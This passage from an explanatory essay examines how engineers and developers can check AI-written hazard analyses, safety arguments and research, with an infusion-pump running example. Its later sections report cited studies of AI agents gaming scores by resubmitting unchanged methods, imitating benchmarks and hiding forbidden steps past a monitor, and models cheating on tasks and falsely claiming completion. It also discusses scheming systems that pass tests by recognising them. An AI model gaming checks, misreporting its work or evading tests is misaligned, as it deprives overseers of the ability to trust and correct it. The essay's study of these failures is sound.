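The proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the code. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a proof about a model of a system covers the real system only if the model allows everything the real system can do. For the pump, the model might assume that the clock runs at the right speed, the compiler is correct and the unproved code for the buttons reports every press.

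The proof would probably also assume that the battery readings are right. Such a proof would not have covered the shutdowns that could follow a false battery-health value in version 5.10.2 of the Ivenix software. To check this assumption, the engineer would have to run real pumps on new and worn batteries and compare the readings with how long each pump runs.

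## Checking AI-produced hazard analyses and safety arguments

Someone has to think of a false battery reading before anyone can test for one or mention it in a specification. Engineers do a hazard analysis to find such possibilities. A language model can write one in minutes, as a table with dozens of rows, and the engineer then has to decide whether to rely on it.

The reviewer has to read each row of a hazard analysis and judge whether it is true and how much it matters, because she can't run the analysis and compare its output with an expected value, as she can with the alarm code. The worst defect is a missing hazard. If the analysis leaves out the possibility that a nurse might silence an alarm 70 times, nobody writes a requirement, a test or a proof about it, and every later check can still pass.

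Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives two more reasons why these analyses are hard to check. First, nobody can confirm before a product is in use that an analysis covers every failure that could cause harm, because some failures become known only through accidents, often years later. Second, competent engineers disagree, and Siddique expects five of them to draw five different diagrams of how the same system could fail. The engineer therefore has no known correct analysis to check against, only other people's analyses, which may also have gaps.

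### A small analysis of the battery alarm

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a widely used method of hazard analysis. It looks especially for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact unsafely. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe five steps, which might go like this for the pump:

1. Define the accidents and hazards. One hazard is that the battery runs out and the patient stops receiving a drug.
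2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. The alarm software controls the loudspeaker. The nurse controls the pump, for example by plugging it in or pausing an alarm.
3. Identify the *unsafe control actions*. The analyst takes each action in the control structure and considers four ways it could be unsafe.
4. Find the causes. The alarm might sound late because the software still uses the old battery's charge after a swap.
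5. Write safety requirements. The software must read the charge again after every swap.

The table shows step 3 for one action, sounding the one-minute alarm.

| Way the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The battery has a minute left and no alarm sounds |
| Provided when it does harm | The alarm keeps sounding on a full battery, so nurses learn to ignore it |
| Too early or too late | The alarm sounds with ten seconds left |
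| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The alarm stops after one beep in a noisy ward |

Software can make sure that nobody skips a row in a hazard analysis table. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type. A language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies.

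But the model writes the hazards and the control structure freely. If it leaves the nurse out of the control structure, the tool creates no slots for her actions, and the finished table looks complete even though it has no row about pausing an alarm. The engineer should therefore check the control structure before reading the rows that depend on it.

### What experts found in AI-written analyses

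Qi and colleagues ran an early test of ChatGPT on two systems, an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions it identified with lists that experts had published. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new items but missed some of the experts'. When they guided it through the method step by step, it found everything on the experts' lists and more. The best results came when experts examined each answer before asking the next question, which also took the most time and skill.

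The comparison could not reveal a hazard that both the experts and ChatGPT had missed. ChatGPT may also have seen the published lists in training.

In the study, a prompt built around STPA's structure raised the share of correct items by about six percentage points compared with a general prompt, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct items per control action. An engineer who graded only whether the listed items were correct would choose the STPA prompt, even though it left out more correct items.

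Siddique cites other studies that graded what the models wrote. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated. Another study tested four models on HAZOP, a method common in the process industries, and found that only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They collected 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, each analysed by certified safety engineers and all concerning one malfunction, drive force that the driver did not ask for. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then analysed 1,000 of the cases. Each model received the malfunction, the driving situation and three solved examples, and had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the risk. An AI judge compared the descriptions with the engineers'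 versions, and its scores agreed closely with engineers' grades on a sample of 180.

The models nearly always identified the people at risk. They did much worse at matching the engineers' account of how the malfunction would lead to an accident in that situation. The best average score for this was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models often left out a bend, a slippery road or poor visibility, any of which could decide whether the driver can avoid a crash. In one case, the engineers described a collision on a downhill road with a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. The paper's summary of that situation does not mention the slope either, so the model may not have been given this detail.

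The models' risk ratings were poor. Engineers rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and how easily the driver could prevent it, and a table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an ASIL. The best model got the ASIL right in 53% of cases, but a model can do fairly well on that measure by favouring the most common ASIL. The best result was 0.261 on a score that gives every level equal weight and has a maximum of 1. A few simple rules that used no AI scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

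Some of these mistakes would remove safeguards. The models judged that 14.9% of the cases engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C needed only ordinary quality management. When the prompt told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. An engineer might well find the second set of ratings more convincing because each came with an explanation.

Wu and colleagues gave the models the hazard, so their results don't show how often a model would have left it off the list. The study also covered only one malfunction, and newer models may do better.

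Models sometimes invent numbers too. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), a study of AI-written engineering documents, found that a model asked for a limit on some property of a system would supply a figure without any analysis behind it. If a hazard table gives the chance of a battery sensor fault as one in a million hours, the engineer should ask for the test data or calculation behind it. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes linking every AI-generated item in a medical device analysis to its source, which makes such rows easier to check but doesn't help the engineer find missing ones.

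### Evidence on safety arguments

A *safety argument* is the reasoning in a safety case that connects its claims to the evidence. For the pump, one claim might be that the nurse always gets a warning before the battery runs out, and the evidence might be 3,000 simulated discharges without a failure. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt the argument. In this example, one defeater might be that all the simulated batteries were new. A company could ask a language model to write the argument or to look for defeaters.

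In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on these uses and concluded that none had demonstrated that the models were effective. Only eight described a study of effectiveness. Four quizzed a model on matters such as the notation for safety arguments, which it could have learned from manuals online. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one of these, a model looked for defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had listed.

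Graydon and Lehman object that such examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model may have repeated them. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what a real aircraft project has to show. Nobody knows how many defeaters a given argument should have, so matching a human list does not show that the search was thorough.

They also argue that language models only replicate patterns from their training data. This claim is harder to maintain now that AI agents have written a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the objections to the studies do not depend on the claim. In July 2026, *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* still described the lack of systematic evaluation as a gap in this research.

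A company should also compare the model with cheaper alternatives. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models learn common patterns of defeaters, people could use a checklist of those patterns instead. For the pump, one item might be whether the tests used worn batteries.

### Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and models notice different kinds of flaw in reasoning. The study used moral judgements about pictures, not hazard analyses. Each of 400 scenarios came with an AI model's verdict and a step-by-step explanation of it. The researchers left some of the explanations sound and put one error into each of the others, which was an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction,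 they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest.

They then asked 800 crowd workers, each of whom read one example, whether the reasoning contained an error. Six models answered the same question.

| Error | Share that people detected | Share that models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound examples, so some of the 39% may have been lucky guesses. People who missed an error trusted the reasoning about as much as others trusted sound reasoning. Confident wording made errors harder to spot. The overall detection rate was 41%, compared with 47% for neutral wording.

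Asking a model again did not help much. In a further test with five attempts at each example, 58% of the omissions went undetected all five times.

Changing the question helped far more. With the general question, the model in this test detected 31% of omissions. When the prompt defined the three kinds of error, it detected 79%, though it still raised a false alarm on 20% of sound examples. When asked specifically to look for a missing premise, it detected 90% but raised a false alarm on half of the sound examples. Likewise, if the engineer asks an AI reviewer "What is missing?", it may name something even when the analysis has no gap, and she then has to investigate each suggestion.

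The rates for hazard analyses could be higher or lower. A safety engineer knows more about pumps than a crowd worker and should spend longer on the task. Some readers may also have considered the deleted steps too obvious to state. But a hazard table reads just as well with a row missing, whereas someone reading an argument can sometimes notice that a conclusion does not follow from the steps before it.

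### Estimating how many hazards are missing

The engineer can get a second analysis from someone who has not seen the first, rather than relying on readers to notice gaps. Comparing the two lists of hazards reveals some of what each omitted. Their overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, through a method called *capture-recapture*. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

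Suppose the first analysis of the pump lists 40 hazards, the second lists 30, and 24 appear in both. The second analysis found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, and it found 30, there must be 50 in total:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 46 different hazards between them (40 + 30 − 24), so about 4 remain unfound. If only 15 hazards appeared in both, the estimated total would be 80, and about 25 would remain unfound.

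In practice, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Give both analysts the same description of the pump, and set the scope and level of detail in advance.
2. Keep the analyses apart until both are finished. If one analyst is an AI model, it should start a new conversation without access to the other list.
3. Have a person decide which entries describe the same hazard.
4. Calculate the estimate, and then study the hazards that only one analysis found. If the second analysis alone mentions battery swaps, for example, the first may have ignored maintenance altogether.

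The third step can greatly change the estimate. If the person recognises only 12 of the 24 matches, the estimated total doubles from 50 to 100. Tetteh and colleagues had this problem when they compared analyses from different models. An early version of their tool reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later version compared the words in each entry, but its match rates were still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those of a program that compared meanings.

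Because of chance, the number of unfound hazards in the first example could plausibly be anywhere from none to about nine, even if the two analyses are independent and the matching is perfect.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the pump really has 80 hazards. Each analysis has a 90% chance of finding each of the 40 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 40 obscure ones. On average, each lists 40 hazards, and about 33 appear in both. The formula gives a total of about 49, and the two lists together contain about 47. The engineer would conclude that about two hazards remain, when the true number is about 33.

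The formula goes wrong because it counts the overlap as evidence that both analyses are thorough, but here they overlap because both found the same easy hazards. A hazard that neither analyst could have thought of doesn't affect the estimate.

Two language models are especially likely to overlap in this way, since models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts listed the limitations of published medical research papers. The models mostly named the same limitations as each other, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones.

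The company should therefore have a person do at least one of the analyses, preferably someone with a different background, such as a nurse or a technician who repairs pumps. It could also use a different method for the second analysis. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, for example, the analyst works out how each part could fail and what would follow. This may reveal a worn battery contact that would be missed in an STPA focused on the nurse and the software.

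The company can also test an analysis against old faults that hospitals reported, as it would test its code reviewers. The company's own unpublished reports are better for this test because a language model's training data may include information about public recalls.

A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that the list is complete. The count also treats all hazards alike. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* points out that severe harm can come from rare, indirect or interaction-based scenarios, and two analyses may well both miss those. The paper therefore aims to improve coverage and make uncertainty visible, not to prove that an analysis is complete.

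### Reviewing a finished analysis or making one first

All of this requires a second analysis, which takes much more work than reading the first. Suppose the AI's list is the one with 30 hazards, out of a true total of 50. Working alone, the engineer would find 40, including 16 of the 20 that the AI missed. If she reads the AI's list first, she may spend most of her time checking its 30 rows and find only six of the missing 20. The company would then have 36 hazards instead of 46. It also couldn't estimate how many hazards remain, because once she has seen the AI's list, the overlap can't be used to judge how thorough either search was.

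The figure of six is invented, but Siddique gives reasons to expect an effect of this kind. An AI-written analysis suggests which sorts of failure are relevant, so other sorts become harder to think of. Checking listed rows is a bounded task with visible progress, while looking for unlisted hazards is open-ended. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60–70% of their effort on the listed rows. An engineer who does think of a new hazard may also doubt herself because the AI did not mention it. Research on automation bias supports this theory, but Siddique did not test it experimentally.

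*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence from a related task. Thirty-four students looked for flaws such as vague wording and contradictions in the written requirements for two video games, inspecting one document with ChatGPT's help and the other without it. The students detected flaws less accurately with ChatGPT and saved no significant amount of time. Those who used it in the first session also improved less by the second. The students were novices and the models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so experienced engineers with newer models might do better.

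The company has three main choices:

| Arrangement | Cost in the engineer's time | Effect on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| She reviews the AI's finished analysis | Reading and correcting the rows | The AI's list may narrow her search, and there is no estimate of what remains |
| She makes her own analysis, then asks the AI for gaps | A full analysis, plus checking the AI's suggestions | She searches freely, but the AI has seen her list, so there is no estimate |
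| She and the AI work apart, then someone compares the lists | A full analysis, plus matching the lists and settling differences | Both search freely, and the overlap gives an estimate |

Only the first arrangement saves much labour. In the other two, the engineer does nearly all the work she would have done without the AI, though the company gets a more complete list. Managers who see a model produce a draft in minutes may not budget for that work, and Siddique warns that they may shorten the schedule instead. According to Graydon and Lehman, the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, which nobody can automate, so a company may save little more than typing time.

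Some compromises take less work than a full second analysis. Before opening the AI's draft, the engineer could spend an hour drawing her own control structure and listing the worst things that could happen to a patient. She would then be more likely to notice if the draft leaves out the nurse or the battery supplier. The company could also limit the full second analysis to functions that could interrupt or change a dose. The engineer should identify those functions before she reads the draft, because choosing them is itself a judgement about hazards.

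## Checking AI-produced research and the safety conclusions drawn from it

Hazard analyses often depend on research. The pump's software, for example, estimates the remaining charge from a battery gauge, so someone has to find out whether the gauge stays accurate as batteries age. Suppose the company asks an AI agent to investigate this using the records of 60 hospital pumps. The agent returns its code and a ten-page paper concluding that the gauge stays accurate to within two minutes for three years. The engineer has to decide whether the alarm can rely on that conclusion.

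### Reading, rerunning and replicating

A reviewer can check AI-produced research by reading the paper, rerunning its code on the same data, or replicating the study with new data. Each usually takes more work than the one before and can expose different faults.

| Check | What it can expose | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | All 60 pumps came from one hospital, so the conclusion is too broad | The paper says two minutes, but the code gives four |
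| Rerunning the code | The numbers in the paper don't match the code's output | The code silently drops the records of pumps that shut down |
| Replicating with new data | Gauges at other hospitals are less accurate | Both studies used pumps at room temperature, and the gauge fails in a cold ambulance |

Rerunning faulty code only reproduces the faulty result. To find the dropped records, the engineer would have to read the code or ask someone to write a new analysis from the paper's description.

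Such work can find errors that readers have missed for years. *Pandora's Box* (2024) describes a 2010 economics paper that promoted austerity as a way to reduce national debt and strongly influenced European policy. Its errors came to light three years later, when a PhD student tried to replicate the findings. The paper's authors supplied their data and admitted the errors, but maintained that their conclusions were sound.

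### What peer reviewers find

Journals check manuscripts mostly by having people read them. An editor sends each one to a few experts, who comment on it and recommend whether to publish it. Researchers have measured how much these reviewers miss by planting errors in papers. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

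Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal, three papers that each contained nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed between 67% and 71%. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

Error counts can understate what a reviewer noticed. One reviewer from the eight-error experiment wrote to Times Higher Education that he had told the journal the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three of the flaws, and offered to look for more. The experiment could have credited him with only three errors, though the editor had learned enough to reject the paper. An incomplete list matters more with an AI agent, because if the company sends back the three criticisms,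 the agent may repair those flaws and resubmit a paper that still contains the other five.

A checklist may help reviewers catch omissions, as it seems to in code review. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with a checklist tool were better than journals' usual review process at detecting when clinical trial reports left out necessary information.

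A paper's result also affects how many errors reviewers find in it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment with 210 reviewers and two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version that showed no difference, and rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical. An engineer who hopes the gauge is accurate may likewise read a reassuring paper less critically than a worrying one. She could guard against this by judging the methods before looking at the result.

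### AI reviewers of scientific papers

AI models now review papers too. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers published in *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could also read the papers' code and supplementary files. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

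| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have improved their averages, since the human reviewers had no limit and also listed small points. The models' typical mistakes included misunderstanding the conventions of a subfield and losing track of material in long papers.

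AI reviewers also repeated each other more than human reviewers did. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because people listed about twice as many criticisms, and longer lists contain more pairs that can't match. Even so, a company would probably learn more from one AI reviewer and one person than from two AI reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct.

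Nobody knows how many flaws the 82 papers contained, so the study can't give a miss rate.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two AI models as reviewers by planting 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to an AI conference, after checking that a reader could detect each one. For example, a paper might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up in its abstract and a 2.25-fold one in its results. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check the numbers and figures against the rest of the paper.

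With the ordinary request, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with model size when the tables show it rising. Giving the models the figures made them detect fewer errors and give higher scores. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. The models also gave similar scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and papers they had clearly accepted.

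Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are considerably weaker than current leading models, so the 78% miss rate probably doesn't apply to a reviewer a company would buy today. The effect of the extra instruction is more likely to apply to current models. This effect resembles the finding that AI reviewers detect far more omissions in an argument when the request defines what to look for.

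### AI agents that ran whole studies

Peer review is also a noisy way to judge whether an AI agent can do good research. In 2014 and again in 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation, in which they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to grade the result.

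Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to research each of two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data have become too different for a model to handle. The human authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. They started with hypotheses much like the human authors' but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests, often on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

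Rerunning the code would not have exposed this defect. The agents had supplied code to reproduce their results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The results were real but did not support the conclusion. Finding this required a reader who understood the question, and Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on it. Few companies could find such a reviewer for every AI-written paper.

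The agents' own AI review system never accepted either paper over many rounds of revision, and its final reviews raised most of the experts' main objections. But those reviews listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the study. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

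Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A proper test would need to include good papers, to measure the false alarm rate. The study also covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

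AI agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief, in smaller language models. An agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score from three to five public benchmarks. This process repeated for up to two days.

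For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the AI's result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

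The study shows how a company can make AI research easier to check. Before seeing any result, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper afterwards. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if it found undisclosed differences between them. A separate program scored the methods without showing the agents the test questions.

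Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. None of these became a reported result. The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only cheating that an AI monitor caught.

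The scores are also no more reliable than the benchmarks. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, say their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

### The AI Security Institute's argument

A developer may want to use AI researchers to show that its next AI system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could go catastrophically wrong even if the AI researchers are not secretly working against anyone. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

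Their argument starts with what the developer needs, which they call an *overall safety assessment*. This is an estimate, based on all the available research, of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming. The developer deploys the system if the estimate is low enough.

Producing this estimate involves *hard-to-supervise tasks*, by which Bowkis and colleagues mean tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task that only lacks clear criteria can still be easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how.

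One hard-to-supervise task is deciding what a measurement means. The pump company can age some batteries and see whether the gauge goes wrong, but a developer can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. The developer has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they reveal about the real system. Combining many results is also hard to supervise when the same mistake could affect several of them.

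Human researchers make errors in such judgements too. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. Later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on powerful AI can't depend on this kind of correction, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

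They then give five reasons why errors may be harder to find in AI research than in human research:

1. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. This training tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they don't.
2. AI systems may make mistakes that people would not. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under test that it is taking a test. A reviewer may not think to check file names.
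3. Errors in AI research may be more closely related, because copies of the same model share their training and therefore their blind spots.
4. AI systems can produce far more research than people can. An assessment might cite hundreds of papers, with connections between them that nobody has time to trace.
5. The safety of a very advanced system might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

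The third reason has the most direct support. Programs by different AI agents often failed on the same inputs in Ron and colleagues' experiment, and AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. Evidence on the fourth comes from one software company, where the number of unreviewed code changes grew roughly ninefold as AI increased the volume of work. The fifth is hard to test now because it concerns future systems.

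The evidence for the first two reasons is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of attempts. These figures show that AI systems produce misleading work, but they don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written research than in comparable human research. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

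The problem could get worse when AI systems also choose what to measure. People selected the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study, but if an agent designs a flawed measure of honesty, every later study that tries to improve scores on that measure will have the same flaw.

### Ten sound papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI system is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how such systems behave. The numbers below are invented to show how much that shared dependence can matter.

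Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming. Each paper reports a different test, and a system that isn't scheming always passes. The tests all rely on the assumption that the system can't tell it is being tested. If that is true, a scheming system has a 50% chance of passing each test. There is a 10% chance that it is false, in which case a scheming system behaves well and passes every test.

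If each paper depended on a separate assumption of this kind, a scheming system would pass any one test 55% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) and all ten about 0.25% of the time (0.55¹⁰). After ten passes, the chance that the system is scheming would be about 1 in 1,600.

If all ten papers depend on the same assumption, the calculation changes:

chance that a scheming system passes all ten = 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 10.1%

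The first part, which is tiny, covers the case where the tests work. The second covers the case where the assumption is false, so all ten tests fail together and detect nothing.

| Evidence | Chance that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 1 in 5 |
| Ten papers with separate assumptions | about 1 in 1,600 |
| Ten papers with one shared assumption | about 1 in 41 |
| A hundred papers with the same shared assumption | about 1 in 41 |
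| The ten papers with a shared assumption, plus one with a separate assumption | about 1 in 73 |

A developer that treated the ten papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 40. Ninety more papers of the same kind would hardly change the risk, but a single paper that didn't depend on the shared assumption would nearly halve it.

A reviewer who read the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong, because each could state its assumption openly and give a fair estimate of its uncertainty. Someone therefore has to review the papers together. The developer could list each paper's assumptions, mark those that recur, and fund research that doesn't rely on them, but this only works for assumptions that someone has noticed.

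Bowkis and colleagues are doubtful about simpler remedies. An AI agent could select a few key papers so that people had less to combine, but the assessment would depend on the agent's selection. Researchers have also proposed *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, for example by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues think some of the smaller questions would still require difficult judgements, and that existing methods don't include a way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

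### Whether checking is easier than producing

Plans to use AI for safety research often depend on people being able to check work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If he is right, people could supervise AI researchers more capable than themselves, at least for a while, and could train them by rewarding good work.

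Checking work is often easier than producing it. A completed sudoku takes less time to check than to solve, and a peer reviewer spends hours on a paper that took months to write. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers also recognised flaws in papers that the agents had been unable to improve.

A check can be much easier than the original work and still be inadequate. The BMJ's reviewers needed far less time than a clinical trial takes, but they missed about two thirds of the major errors. For someone deciding whether to accept AI research, the share of errors missed matters more than the time saved.

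John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that checking work is not generally easier than producing it. People often support the opposite view with mathematical puzzles whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

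The counterexample shows that Leike's principle has exceptions, but not how common they are in research. A program that prints one word is easy to check because of how its author wrote it. Someone who commissions research can likewise ask for a form that is easier to check, such as a machine-checked proof, an analysis with each step separated, or a method described before the results are known. Some questions can't be answered in such a form, and one of them may be what a substitute measurement implies about a future AI system.

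Carlsmith takes a position between these two. He ranks research by how well people can evaluate it:

- The easiest kind is what he calls *number-go-up* research, where people mainly ask whether a clear measurement improved. Chen and colleagues' study is a good example.
- In *normal science*, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is right. He includes physics, biology and mathematics here, along with much experimental alignment research.
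- The hardest is *conceptual research*, which people can't test by experiment or formal proof and have to evaluate by thinking about it. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science because people have a good record of evaluating it. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people agree much less. He therefore proposes starting with experimental work. AI systems could do a huge amount of it, and some of it would improve the methods for evaluating everything else. For example, they could test which kinds of AI assistance help people find errors, or study how an AI system's behaviour on tasks people can check relates to its behaviour on tasks they can't.

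He also points out that companies in many other fields will need to evaluate AI research, so they have a commercial reason to solve the same problems. But he warns that their solutions might come too late, and that mistakes in other fields may do less harm.

Bowkis and colleagues would dispute how much safety research is easy to evaluate. Even a routine search for bad behaviour in a model requires judgements about which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous answer. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, both questions were experimental, and the agents still failed mainly on such judgements. But the human experts recognised the failures, as Carlsmith's optimism about normal science would predict. Neither study tested whether experts would notice a subtler mistake in a good paper.

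### Automation collapse

A developer might try to avoid these judgements by testing AI-produced safety methods without examining the reasoning behind them, but according to the argument known as *automation collapse*, this saves less human work than it seems to. For example, AI agents might invent a new way to train a safe AI system, and the developer might accept it without anyone understanding why it should work, because the resulting system passes experiments that people designed.

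The developer still needs a reason to believe that a system which passes those experiments is safe. The agents may have tried thousands of methods, and some could pass by exploiting weaknesses in the experiments. A good reason would have to cover the whole arrangement, including what the agents are allowed to change, how hard they search and why the experiments would expose an unsafe result. People designed that arrangement, so the automated approach is in this sense a human-written safety method and deserves the same scrutiny as any other.

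Chen and colleagues' study fits this description. The agents invented the training methods, but people chose the benchmarks, kept one hidden, and limited what the agents could do. Anyone who wants to rely on the resulting models needs to know whether those choices were good enough for the intended use.

Automation can still be useful under this argument, since agents can search much faster than people. But the argument implies that the developer should write down its reasons for trusting the arrangement before the agents start. If the reasons are good, the developer should also ask whether a simpler arrangement would work. For example, training one model specifically to find situations in which another misbehaves would be easier to analyse than letting an agent invent its own tests.

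A developer can avoid the collapse by letting AI systems supply the reasoning too, including new kinds of experiments and explanations of what they show. But people then have to check that reasoning, which brings back the hard-to-supervise tasks.

How much this matters depends on how hard the test is to justify. The battery gauge test is easy to justify. If the company runs enough pumps of different ages under realistic conditions until their batteries are empty, the result shows directly how accurate the gauge is, so it doesn't matter much how the agent wrote its paper. Nobody has such a test for a claim that a future AI system will not scheme.

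### Which disagreements measurement could settle

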